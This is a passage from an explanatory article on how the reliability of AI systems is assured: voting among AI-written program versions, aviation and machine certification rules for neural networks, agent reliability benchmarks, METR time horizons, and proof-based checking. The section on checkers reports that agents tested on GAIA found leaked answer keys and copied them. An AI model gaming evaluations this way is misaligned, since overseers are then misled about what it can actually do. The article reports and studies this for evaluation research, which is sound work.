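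Ron and colleagues then tried every possible group of three programs. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a majority vote of three failed 131 times. 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

Most of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times, more than all the others combined. Without it, the average single program would have failed about 173 times. Somewhat more acceptance testing would probably have caught it, because a program with that failure rate has only a 12% chance of passing 200 random tests.

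Voting reduced errors from the shared mistake much less. The published counts imply that about 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. On those inputs, a randomly chosen program was wrong about 38% of the time, and a majority vote of three programs was wrong about 31%.

### Correlated versions can still help

The results of these experiments are disappointing only in comparison with what we would expect if the programs failed independently. The table gives failures per million inputs. The independence figures are calculated from each program's own failure rate.

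| | Average single version | Majority of three, if independent | Majority of three, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example with one hard input in ten | 10,000 | 298 | 2,800 |
| Students' programs, 1986 | 700 | 1 | 40 |
| NASA's 20 programs | 6,000 | At most 108 | 200 |
| AI agents' programs, 2026 | 387 | 0.3 | 131 |

In the three experiments, voting reduced failures by a factor of between 3 and 30. Many engineers would find that useful, as long as they don't claim the much larger reduction that independent failures would give. In their review *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) similarly consider it clear that diversity brings some improvement, but they found no agreement on how much, and they think it is hard to work out how reliable any particular system is.

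### Choosing versions with different weak spots

The worked example assumed that the same inputs are hard for both versions. Suppose instead that each version has its own hard tenth of inputs, unrelated to the other's. Only 1% of inputs are hard for both, and the two versions fail together on 0.01% of inputs, as independence predicts. If the two sets of hard inputs don't overlap, the versions never fail together. In the formula, the *covariance* of the two versions' difficulties replaces the variance, and it can be zero or negative.

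Engineers should therefore look for versions that tend to fail on different inputs. For example, low sun can blind a camera without affecting radar. Training two networks on separately collected data may help for the same reason, but splitting one data set between them helps little with kinds of scene missing from the whole set.

The versions can also have different tasks. One network could look for pedestrians while another component checks for anything solid in the car's path, without identifying it. In the Tempe crash, the lidar kept locating Elaine Herzberg while the software changed its classification of her.

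Despite these differences, some inputs may be hard for several models, because heavy rain, for example, can affect several sensors at once. Nagao and Machida used only cameras, so their results do not show how much lidar or radar would add. Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware engineers analyse how redundant parts could fail together and change the design to prevent it, rather than relying on chance for diversity. One aircraft had crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

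### How much credit a safety argument can take

Suppose two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 100, and the car brakes if either detects someone. If the maker knows nothing about how their errors are related, it can claim only that both miss at most one pedestrian in 100, since they might miss exactly the same people. A majority vote of three such detectors could miss up to 1.5 in 100, more than a single detector misses. This worst case occurs when every missed pedestrian is missed by exactly two of the three.

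To claim more, the maker has to run the detectors on the same scenes and count how often they fail together. By the 3/p rule, claiming that both detectors miss the same person in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters takes about 3,000 independent encounters without a joint miss. Combining detectors can make the claim true, but testing it takes as many encounters as testing the same claim about a single detector.

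That much testing is impossible at the failure rates aviation requires. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures at these rates, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to treat it as an axiom.

Summary measures of diversity can also mislead. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) defines *redundancy effectiveness* as the reliability gain from voting, divided by the gain expected if the versions failed independently. For the 1986 programs, voting reduced failures from 700 to 40 per million, whereas independence would have reduced them to about one. A calculation of this kind gives an effectiveness of 94%, even though the system failed about 40 times as often as independence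 predicts. A safety case should therefore report the joint failure rate, along with the versions and conditions the maker tested.

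## Certification rules for learned functions in aircraft, machines and cars

The maker of a learned function usually has to convince someone outside the company that its proofs, tests and safety case are good enough. For an aircraft, that is a regulator, who must approve the equipment before it goes into service. Aviation has some of the most detailed guidance on learned functions, though most of it is still in draft. The guidance keeps learned functions out of roles where a failure could be disastrous.

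### Tracing requirements to code

Makers of conventional airborne software follow DO-178C, a standard that American and European regulators accept. They write the requirements, trace each one to the code that implements it, and trace the code back to the requirements. They then test the software against the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests ran. Code that no test reached may do something nobody asked for, so they have to explain or remove it.

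How strictly they must do this depends on the *development assurance level*, which runs from A, for software whose failure could bring the aircraft down, to D, for software whose failure would have minor effects. Regulators accept software developed to the right level as good enough, and nobody calculates a failure rate for the code.

Most of these checks don't work on a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that no one can trace a requirement to particular weights. Measuring coverage doesn't help either, because every unit takes part in every calculation, so a single test can reach 100%. The network installed on the aircraft may also differ from the one engineers trained, because training uses powerful computers and software unsuitable for an aircraft. The industry had set out similar concerns in SAE International's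 *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), written by a joint committee with the European standards body EUROCAE.

### Learning assurance, step by step

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes to fill the gap with *learning assurance*. In a concept paper published in March 2024, the agency defines this as the planned work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements, cope with new data and withstand disturbances. One of the paper's use cases is a visual landing guidance system, studied with the company Daedalean. For a network that finds the runway in a camera image, the steps would be roughly these:

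1. Write the component's requirements and define its operating domain. Besides the weather and time of day, the domain would cover the brightness and contrast of the image and any blur from vibration.
2. Collect and label the images, check that they represent the whole domain, and set aside test images that share nothing with the training images.
3. Plan the training. This includes choosing the type of network, setting targets for accuracy and stability, and stating how much worse the network might do on new images.
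4. Train the network and compare candidates on a separate set of validation images.
5. Test the chosen network on the test images. Add sensor noise, fog and snow, images from outside the domain, and images designed to fool it.
6. Convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, and record every change that might alter its behaviour.
7. Repeat the tests on that computer, then test the component together with the real sensors.
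8. Check that the test images covered the whole domain and that no verification work is missing.

Conventional methods then apply to the rest of the system. If the engineers retrain the network in response to a poor test result in step 5, they may need new test images, because the old ones have influenced the design.

EASA will at first accept networks trained on labelled data only at levels C and D, and will not accept any that continue to learn in service, because it has little operational experience with learning assurance and there is no agreed way yet to meet some of the objectives at higher levels. The restriction to lower levels also makes sense statistically. American guidance allows a "major" failure, the kind associated with level C, about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the 3/p rule, about 300,000 hours without a failure would support a claim that a network meets that rate. This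 is a lot of testing, but not the impossible amount that level A would require.

Designers of critical systems can sometimes build two independent parts to a lower assurance level than either would need alone. EASA does not allow this reduction inside a learned component, so using two networks that vote would apparently not lower the level required of either.

### Predicting the error rate in use

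Step 3 requires a *generalisation bound*, a limit on the gap between the error rate that developers measured and the rate in use. Statistical learning theory provides bounds that depend on the training data and on how flexible the network is. EASA gives this one:

gap < √( (d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N )

N is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The flexibility d, called the *VC dimension*, is the largest number of inputs that networks of this design can label in every possible way. A very flexible design can fit its training examples without learning anything that carries over to new ones.

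Suppose d is one million and the developers have one million images. Under the formula, the error rate in use will be less than 83 percentage points above the rate in training, a limit too large to be useful. To bring this limit below one percentage point, the developers would need about 124 billion images. EASA acknowledges that for large networks such bounds are often too loose unless applicants have an unreasonable amount of training data.

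The alternative is to measure the error rate on a test set that played no part in training. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits the chance that the measured rate differs from the true rate by ε or more, after n independent tests:

chance ≤ 2 · e^(−2nε²)

For 99.9% confidence, the right-hand side must be 0.001, which gives n = ln(2000) / (2ε²). Estimating the error rate to within 0.01 therefore takes about 38,000 samples, and estimating it to within 0.0001 takes about 380 million.

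The size of the network doesn't appear in this formula, so the same number of test samples is enough for a network with four thousand weights or a hundred million. The formula holds only if the developers choose the final network before they test it. If they try 100 candidates on the same images and keep the best, they need about 61,000 samples instead of 38,000 for the same guarantee.

As with the 3/p rule, the samples must be independent and come from real use, so counting each landing as one sample is safer than counting each image. The 380 million samples would then be about as many flights as all the aircraft of one type make in their working lives, according to the estimate Bloomfield and Rushby use.

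Hoeffding's inequality requires many samples because it has to hold for any error rate, including 50%, where chance affects the result most. A developer whose network makes no errors in testing needs far fewer. With a calculation like the 3/p rule, but at 99.9% confidence, the developer needs about 69,000 error-free samples to show that the error rate is below 0.0001.

Either way, the result is an average, which can hide failures in rare conditions such as snow. EASA therefore also asks for tests of unusual cases across the whole operating domain.

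### A network that suggests altitudes

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with individual products instead of general guidance. Collins Aerospace brought it a small neural network that suggests the best cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. The two chose this function as a low-risk trial. It is at level D, and a pilot decides whether to follow each suggestion.

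According to Bezzecchi and colleagues (Cofer works for Collins), the company submitted a paper covering the network's design, operating domain, training data, training procedure and test results. The FAA then agreed in writing on how this evidence could satisfy the existing airworthiness rules. The network was only one part of a larger piece of software, but the FAA did not relax its requirements for that reason.

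The project shows that a learned function can get through the existing process, but it was an easy case. The network replaced an algorithm, so engineers could presumably calculate the intended answer for any input, much as the designers of the collision-avoidance safety net could look it up in a table. Nobody can calculate the intended answer for a camera image of a runway. The pilot also has time to think about a poor suggestion, but not when a landing system loses the runway in the last few seconds.

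### Unfinished rules

EASA's concept paper is guidance that the agency is still turning into rules. The agency published its first formal proposal on 10 November 2025. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second would follow in 2026 to apply the general framework to each branch of aviation. When EASA (2026) described its programme to Asian and Pacific regulators in September, it mentioned the first proposal but not the second.

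The agency has drafted a broader edition of the concept paper and took comments on it until August 2026. The 2024 edition covers systems that assist a person and systems that act under a person's oversight. EASA (2026) announced that the new draft adds systems that operate with the user at a distance or absent. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error.

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which American and European regulators could accept as they accept DO-178C. It follows much the same steps as learning assurance. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a committee presentation, reports that the first ballot drew about 1,800 comments and that the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, now gives a target of 31 December 2026 and still lists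 the standard as a draft. A companion report of worked examples is due in mid-2027.

The first edition of the standard will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples before release, and only up to level C. Air traffic control software has its own scale, on which the draft goes one level higher than EASA's 2024 paper. Applicants in that field could therefore follow the standard and still not get approval.

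### Sorting machines by use and by technology

Factories and process plants rely on *functional safety*, the discipline behind systems such as the one that stops a press when a hand enters it. Some functional safety standards forbid AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, suggests how engineers could decide whether AI is acceptable in a particular case. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) republished the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence*.

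The scheme grades the way a system uses AI. The examples here, for a robot arm, are invented.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | A network stops the arm when it sees a hand |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make decisions | A network reports that a safety sensor is wearing out |
| B1 | A development tool for a function that can make decisions automatically | A network helps engineers to write the stopping program |
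| B2 | A development tool for a function that cannot | A network helps engineers to write the sensor diagnostics |
| C | Outside the safety system, but affects it indirectly | A network plans smoother movements, so the safety system acts less often |
| D | Outside the safety system and isolated from it | A network schedules the arm's jobs from a separate computer |

The scheme also puts the technology into one of three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology fully under existing safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, such as extra testing or a supervising component, but these are enough to make it as safe as necessary. For Class III, no known methods are enough. A single component can contain technology from more than one class. For example, the libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be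 Class II or III.

At levels A1 to C, Class I technology has to meet only the existing standards, Class II also has to meet requirements suited to its use, and Class III has no accepted route. At level D, the existing standards are enough for technology of any class, even a network that continues to learn in use.

A maker whose network falls into Class III can therefore either switch to technology that engineers can analyse or isolate the network and put the safety function somewhere else. Winther and Fredriksen recommend the second option, containment. Level C fits a component like a nuclear plant's limitation system.

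The scheme is more useful for ruling out combinations than for deciding hard cases. A network that decides when to stop the arm would be "Class II, level A1", and the table's entry for that combination is "appropriate set of requirements". The rest of the document discusses what those requirements might be but does not specify how much testing is enough.

A technical report can only inform, so ISO and IEC, the international bodies behind it, started work on a specification with requirements, TS 22440. *ISO/IEC WD TS 22440*, a notice from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), records that they deleted that project in May 2024. The specification has since become a series, which specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing together. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2, which is to contain guidance.

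### Cars, and the European AI Act

ISO 26262 already covered faults in car electronics, and ISO 21448 covered systems that work as designed but not well enough, such as a camera that low sun can blind. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both to learned components. It requires the maker to derive the component's safety requirements from the hazards of the whole vehicle, specify the data, analyse how the outputs could be wrong, and test the result. The maker must also write an assurance argument, much as AMLAS requires, and watch for problems after the car goes on sale. The standard leaves each maker to justify its own numerical targets.

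Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act is law, but it is much less specific. A high-risk AI system must be appropriately accurate throughout its life, but the article does not define what level of accuracy is appropriate. The instructions for use must state the accuracy figures. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or its surroundings. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans.

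The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment delaying these duties had come into force. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by European safety law.

The EU AI Act amends the laws on aircraft and cars so that future rules for them take its requirements into account. Article 15 doesn't apply to these products directly. EASA presents its November 2025 proposal as the response for aviation and expects the proposed specifications to maintain the current level of safety.

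### Who carries the burden

All of these rules divide the work of assurance between the learned function and the system around it, but in different proportions.

| Rule | Evidence about the function | Protection if the function fails |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's 2024 concept paper | Learning assurance, with a generalisation bound | Levels C and D only, with a person who can override the system |
| FAA's project approvals | Agreed separately for each product | Low-risk uses first |
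| Draft ARP6983/ED-324 | Objectives for data, training and verification | A hazard analysis, which must come out at level C or lower for aircraft |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Depends on the class and the usage level | Supervision, redundancy or complete isolation |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Requirements derived from the vehicle's hazards | Other vehicle components, and monitoring after sale |
| Article 15 | Declared accuracy, maintained over the system's life | Backup or fail-safe plans |

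The aviation authorities ask for the most evidence about the learned function but allow it only in the roles with the least risk. Collins had to document its network thoroughly even though a pilot reviews every suggestion. This is a sensible way to gain experience, but it adds cost where the danger is smallest. Under ISO/IEC TR 5469, a maker can avoid nearly all of the evidence by isolating the network, which costs less if a conventional safety system can provide the required safety alone.

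EASA's limits also rely heavily on the person who can override the system. The agency warned in its September 2026 paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. For example, the operator in the Tempe crash was in the loop but was watching a television show.

### Following a process, or showing what the network does

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft joint standard focuses on how developers build a network rather than on what the finished network does. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for the deployed network and show that it meets them. The requirements would cover how closely its outputs match the right answers, the error to expect in use and the confidence in that estimate, how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and whether the data cover all valid inputs.

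The FAA also wants evidence about the network's behaviour, which it divides into intended and unintended. It counts any output for an input inside the operating domain as intended. By that definition, the network that recognised bears by the snow behind them would show no unintended behaviour on pictures from its domain. The problem would appear only as a higher error rate, and only if the test data included bears without snow.

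Relying on process is harder to justify for learned functions than for conventional software. Regulators trust DO-178C partly because software developed under it has a long record of safe service, and learning assurance has no such record. Developers can also follow the same procedure twice, with different random starting weights, and get two networks that fail on different inputs. EASA tries to limit this by asking applicants to show that their training is reproducible and that small changes to the data or the starting weights have manageable effects.

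SMIRK's developers followed AMLAS when they built the simulated emergency brake, but the finished component still appears to have missed the road worker too often. The process did not prevent the problem, although the records it produced allow an outsider to find it.

The committee behind the draft standard would dispute the criticism. SAE International and EUROCAE describe their approach as performance-based. They go too far in equating safety in machine learning with performance at agreed thresholds, because safety also depends on the rest of the system.

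Evidence of a network's behaviour also depends on how it was gathered. An error rate measured on 38,000 images means little unless the images represent real use and nobody used them to adjust the network. Neither condition can be checked from the error rate, so a regulator has to check how the developers collected the images and who had access to them. The FAA's approach would therefore still need many of the records that learning assurance requires. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee had not agreed on any initial guidance for levels A and B, which would include a landing system that no pilot could correct in time.

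## Language models and agents without a full specification

The certification rules start from written requirements and a declared set of operating conditions. Both are hard to write for an airline's customer-service *agent*, a program in which a language model reads customers' messages, looks up bookings and issues refunds, choosing each step itself. Customers can ask for anything in any words, and the airline's policies leave many cases to judgement. The airline probably rents the model rather than training its own, and other companies use the same model to write software or summarise contracts.

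### What would count as a failure

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure, for a stated period and under stated conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, explain why this definition does not yet work for agents. If an agent skips an identity check but issues the right refund, it is unclear whether it has failed. An agent may also read web pages and use tools that nobody listed in advance, so testers have no operational profile to draw trials from. The software and data around it also keep changing.

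Some requests have a specification. An Air Canada customer asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling to a funeral. The chatbot told him he could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after the trip. The airline's policy did not allow claims after the trip, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him damages. Engineers could have tested the chatbot's answer against the written policy, but they have no similar specification for when a customer asks the airline to make an exception.

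People also leave out requirements because they don't know they have them. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) describes a chemical plant that moved its operators into a central control room. This gave them less control than the company expected, because experienced operators had been noticing new smells and changes in sound as they walked around the plant, and nobody had included these signals in the design.

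Shaw suggests replacing the complete specification with a growing list of *credentials*. Each credential records a property, its value, the confidence it deserves and its source. A hypothetical entry for the airline might be that the agent pays the wrong person in fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests, with 95% confidence, based on 3,000 sampled requests with no wrong payments. The list can be useful long before it is complete, but someone still has to think of each property.

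Assurance is also harder when many systems share one model. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, limits assurance to a system "operating within its defined scope". The airline can define a scope for its agent, but the model's developer can't define one for every use of the model because it doesn't know what customers will build. A proof about the model's weights, of the kind that worked for ACAS Xu, would need a description of the acceptable replies to every possible conversation. If the developer replaces the model, the airline's 3,000 requests are evidence only about the old one.

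### Reliability apart from accuracy

Developers usually run an agent once on a set of tasks and report the share it completed. Rabanser and colleagues studied how agents fail as well as how often. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require a general assistant to browse the web and work with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its airline tasks.

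The researchers ran each task five times under identical conditions, then with five rewordings of the instructions. In other runs, they made tools fail with 20% probability or changed details such as data field names and date formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. Where they could, they turned off random sampling, so the differences between identical runs came from sources such as rounding and server load.

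The scores below come from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which accompanies the paper. A score of 1 is best.

| Group | Measure | Range over the 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome when the task is repeated | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Same mix of actions | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Same order of actions | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Similar cost and time | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
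| | Accuracy kept when data formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Accuracy kept when instructions are reworded | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Higher confidence on successes than on failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Both of these combined | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Mildness of the violations that occur | 0.39–0.88 |

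If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency for that task is

(2p − 1)²

The score is 1 if an agent succeeds in all five runs of a task or fails in all five. Four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Suppose two agents are both 60% accurate. One always completes the same 60% of tasks and scores 1. The other completes each task in three runs out of five and scores 0.04. The airline could give the first agent only the requests it handles well, but it can't do that with the second.

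The least accurate agent completed only 16.7% of tasks but scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than most of the others. An agent that nearly always fails is consistent, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy. The consistency formula in an early version also wrongly gave 0 to any task on which the five runs disagreed, a mistake that four outside readers spotted.

The second predictability measure is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so random ratings would score 0.5. This measure matters most to an airline that wants to pass doubtful cases to its staff. The most accurate agent completed 80% of tasks but scored 0.54, so its confidence ratings were almost useless for identifying the tasks it got wrong.

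Rabanser and colleagues describe most rule violations as low to moderate in severity, but the tracker's scores look worse. The scale gives a minor violation a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1, and the mildness score is 1 minus the average weight. Ten of the 15 agents scored 0.50 or less, so their violations were on average at least medium. However, a language model did the grading and may have misjudged some cases.

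### How slow the progress is

The paper's main conclusion is that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Agents handled broken tools well but often did worse when someone reworded the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

Whether the gains are small depends partly on the scale. The overall score, which leaves out safety, runs from 0.69 to 0.87, so the worst agent falls short of a perfect score by more than twice as much as the best. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *New Paper*, a summary of the preprint, that a straight line through their results would reach full reliability in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

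They also estimate that an agent acting alone where the stakes are high would need to be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate before the pattern of its failures stopped mattering. Neither benchmark could show that an agent is this accurate. By the 3/p rule, completing all 26 airline tasks would only rule out failure rates above about 11%. Repeating the same tasks five times adds little evidence because the repetitions aren't independent. The measures are better for comparing agents and finding weak points than for supporting claims about rare failures.

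### Half the time, or four times in five

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports a different measure, the *50% time horizon*. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred software tasks, runs each agent six times per task, and fits a curve to the agent's success rate against the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. At an 80% success rate, the horizon is slightly over three hours, or about a fifth as long, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*.

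A curve through these two points gives a rough idea of what happens at still higher bars. Suppose the success rate on a task that takes a person t hours is

1 / (1 + (t/16)^b)

For this to equal 80% at three hours, b must be about 0.83. The curve then reaches 90% at a little over an hour and 99% at about four minutes, but these two figures are unreliable extrapolations. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that even measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

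METR expects time horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace. If they do, and they double every four months, a four-minute horizon would reach three hours in less than two years. Requiring a higher success rate would then delay the use of agents without ruling it out.

The uncertainty is large even at 50%. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, ran from 5 to 66 hours. In November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

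The tasks behind METR's chart have clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike much real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's internal data reflect this difference. The length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models completed at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

### One hundred steps

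Long tasks are hard partly because they offer many chances to go wrong. If a task has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To complete the whole task 99% of the time, the agent would need to get each step right 99.99% of the time.

This calculation could be wrong for two reasons. First, an agent can notice and repair its errors. If it repairs nine out of ten, the rate of uncorrected errors falls to 0.1% per step, and the chance of completing the task rises to about 90%. Second, the steps may fail together. METR found that on tasks about as long as GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something about the tasks it always failed apparently caused the failure each time, and trying again would not have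 helped.

An agent has to detect a mistake before it can fix it. When a program fails to compile, the error message lets a coding agent try again. But an agent that misreads an airline's refund policy gets no such message and may repeat the mistake with many other customers.

### Trusting the checker

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but if a model proposes 83 and 97, a single multiplication confirms that they are correct. The check works no matter how the model found the numbers, how often it is wrong, or whether a bit flipped in its memory. Even a very unreliable model can therefore be used for such problems, as long as someone discards its wrong answers.

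Mathematicians can check proofs in the same way. In a *proof assistant* such as Lean, the user writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones. Unlike a language model that writes proofs, the kernel is conventional software that people can read and compare with independently written checkers. The proof certificates that researchers want from neural-network verifiers work on the same principle.

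Programmers can use proof assistants for software as well. Suppose a company asks a model for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and requires a proof that the output is in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this requirement, so the company also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. If both requirements are proved, the program sorts every possible list correctly, which no number of tests could establish. The program could still be too slow to use, because neither requirement limits its running time.

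This is system-level assurance in a very favourable setting. The checker serves as the guard, needs no perception, and has an exact requirement to check against. However, the model may produce nothing acceptable. For a sorting program, the company can wait and ask again, but a guard in a moving car can't reject every proposal and keep waiting.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A kernel checks the formal statement it receives, which may not express what the author meant. Suppose a bank wants proof that no withdrawal can push an account below zero. An engineer represents amounts as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) and states that

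balance − withdrawal ≥ 0

Lean accepts a proof that an account balance never goes below 0, whatever the starting balance and withdrawal, because subtraction on its natural numbers stops at 0, so 3 − 5 is 0. The theorem is true, but it doesn't prevent a customer with 3 pounds from taking out 5.

Shaw cites a real control problem that Nancy Leveson described forty years ago. A computer controlling a chemical reactor was required to leave all "controlled variables" unchanged after a fault. The system's engineers meant physical quantities such as temperature and pressure. The programmers took the phrase to mean values in the software, such as the setting of the valve that let in the catalyst. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened that valve, so the computer left it open, and the reactor overheated. A proof that the program met the requirement as the programmers understood it would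 have been correct.

Models could help write formal specifications, but a model that misunderstands a request can write the wrong specification and then prove that its program meets it. A second model may share the misunderstanding, since language models often make the same mistakes. A person can carefully read the statement of a short theorem even if the proof runs to thousands of lines, but the specification of a large program may be too long to read that carefully.

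### Tests with the wrong answers

Most software comes without proofs, so developers check an agent's code by running tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark in which models repair faults in real programs. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, so some of the models' apparent failures were errors in the tests. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI chose difficult problems.

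The airline tasks in τ-bench had a similar problem. An earlier study found errors in 24 of the original 50, such as wrong answers in the key or ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Agents looked more accurate on these tasks than on the full set, and much better at judging their own performance. On the faulty tasks, the scoring had treated agents as overconfident when they were sure of an answer that was right.

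Checkers can also pass bad work. The researchers found three ways agents could reach GAIA's answers during tests. The file with each task's input also contained the correct answer, some file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and copies of the answers were available online. In many cases the agent went straight to one of these copies. A test that only compares the final answer with the key would count these cases as successes, so a developer who trains a model to pass such tests may be rewarding it for finding the key.

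### Work that no program can check

Much of an agent's work has no answer key. METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI systems, and that METR's researchers scored the tests and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

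The gap may result from how models are trained. Developers have made their models much better at mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that pass an automatic check. This method is harder to apply where nobody can define success, or where success takes months to recognise, as in choosing a research direction. So models have improved fastest on the work that is easiest to check, and their good record there is only weak evidence of how well they do other work.

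People can do the checking instead. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a coding assistant can be useful even if it makes many mistakes, because a programmer reviews what it writes. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant, but they would not let it act alone. But an engineer who needs a day to check work that took the agent ten minutes will be tempted to look less closely, especially after weeks without finding a mistake.

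### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to extend checking by proof to actions in the physical world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), whose authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known figures in AI research. Their approach has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
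- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* provides a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may establish a limit on the probability of harm instead of complete safety.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a reactor is at 180 degrees, and the specification requires it to stay below 200. According to the world model, the temperature rises by at most 2 degrees a minute while the catalyst valve is open. If an AI system proposes to open the valve for eight minutes, the temperature can reach at most 180 + 8 × 2 = 196 degrees, so the verifier accepts the plan. It would reject a plan to open the valve for twelve minutes, which could bring the temperature to 204.

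As with the guard in a Simplex architecture, the guarantee depends on assumptions about everything except the AI system. If a fresh batch of catalyst can raise the temperature by 3 degrees a minute, the approved plan could reach 204 degrees. The proof would still be valid, because the mistake is in the world model.

Critics doubt that anyone can write adequate world models for the harms that matter most. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, not directly to the world, and that a strong guarantee would require detailed models and measurements of systems as complicated as human biology. The specification can also be wrong, even when everyone involved is an expert, as Shaw's reactor shows. It is easy to specify "keep the temperature below 200 degrees", but no one can write "do not harm anyone" in terms that a verifier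 could use.

Supporters can answer that AI systems could write much of the models and proofs, and that a cautious world model can allow for a range of outcomes instead of predicting one exactly. If the model allows for a rise of 1 to 4 degrees a minute, for example, the proof covers every rate in that range. But a wider range rules out more useful actions. At 4 degrees a minute, the verifier could approve less than five minutes of catalyst. For a persuasive message to a million people, a believable range might be so wide that the verifier couldn't approve any message.

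The approach is therefore most promising where engineers already have good equations and a definite limit, as they do for a reactor or an electricity grid. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that set out to develop tools of this kind.

### Is safety a property of the model?

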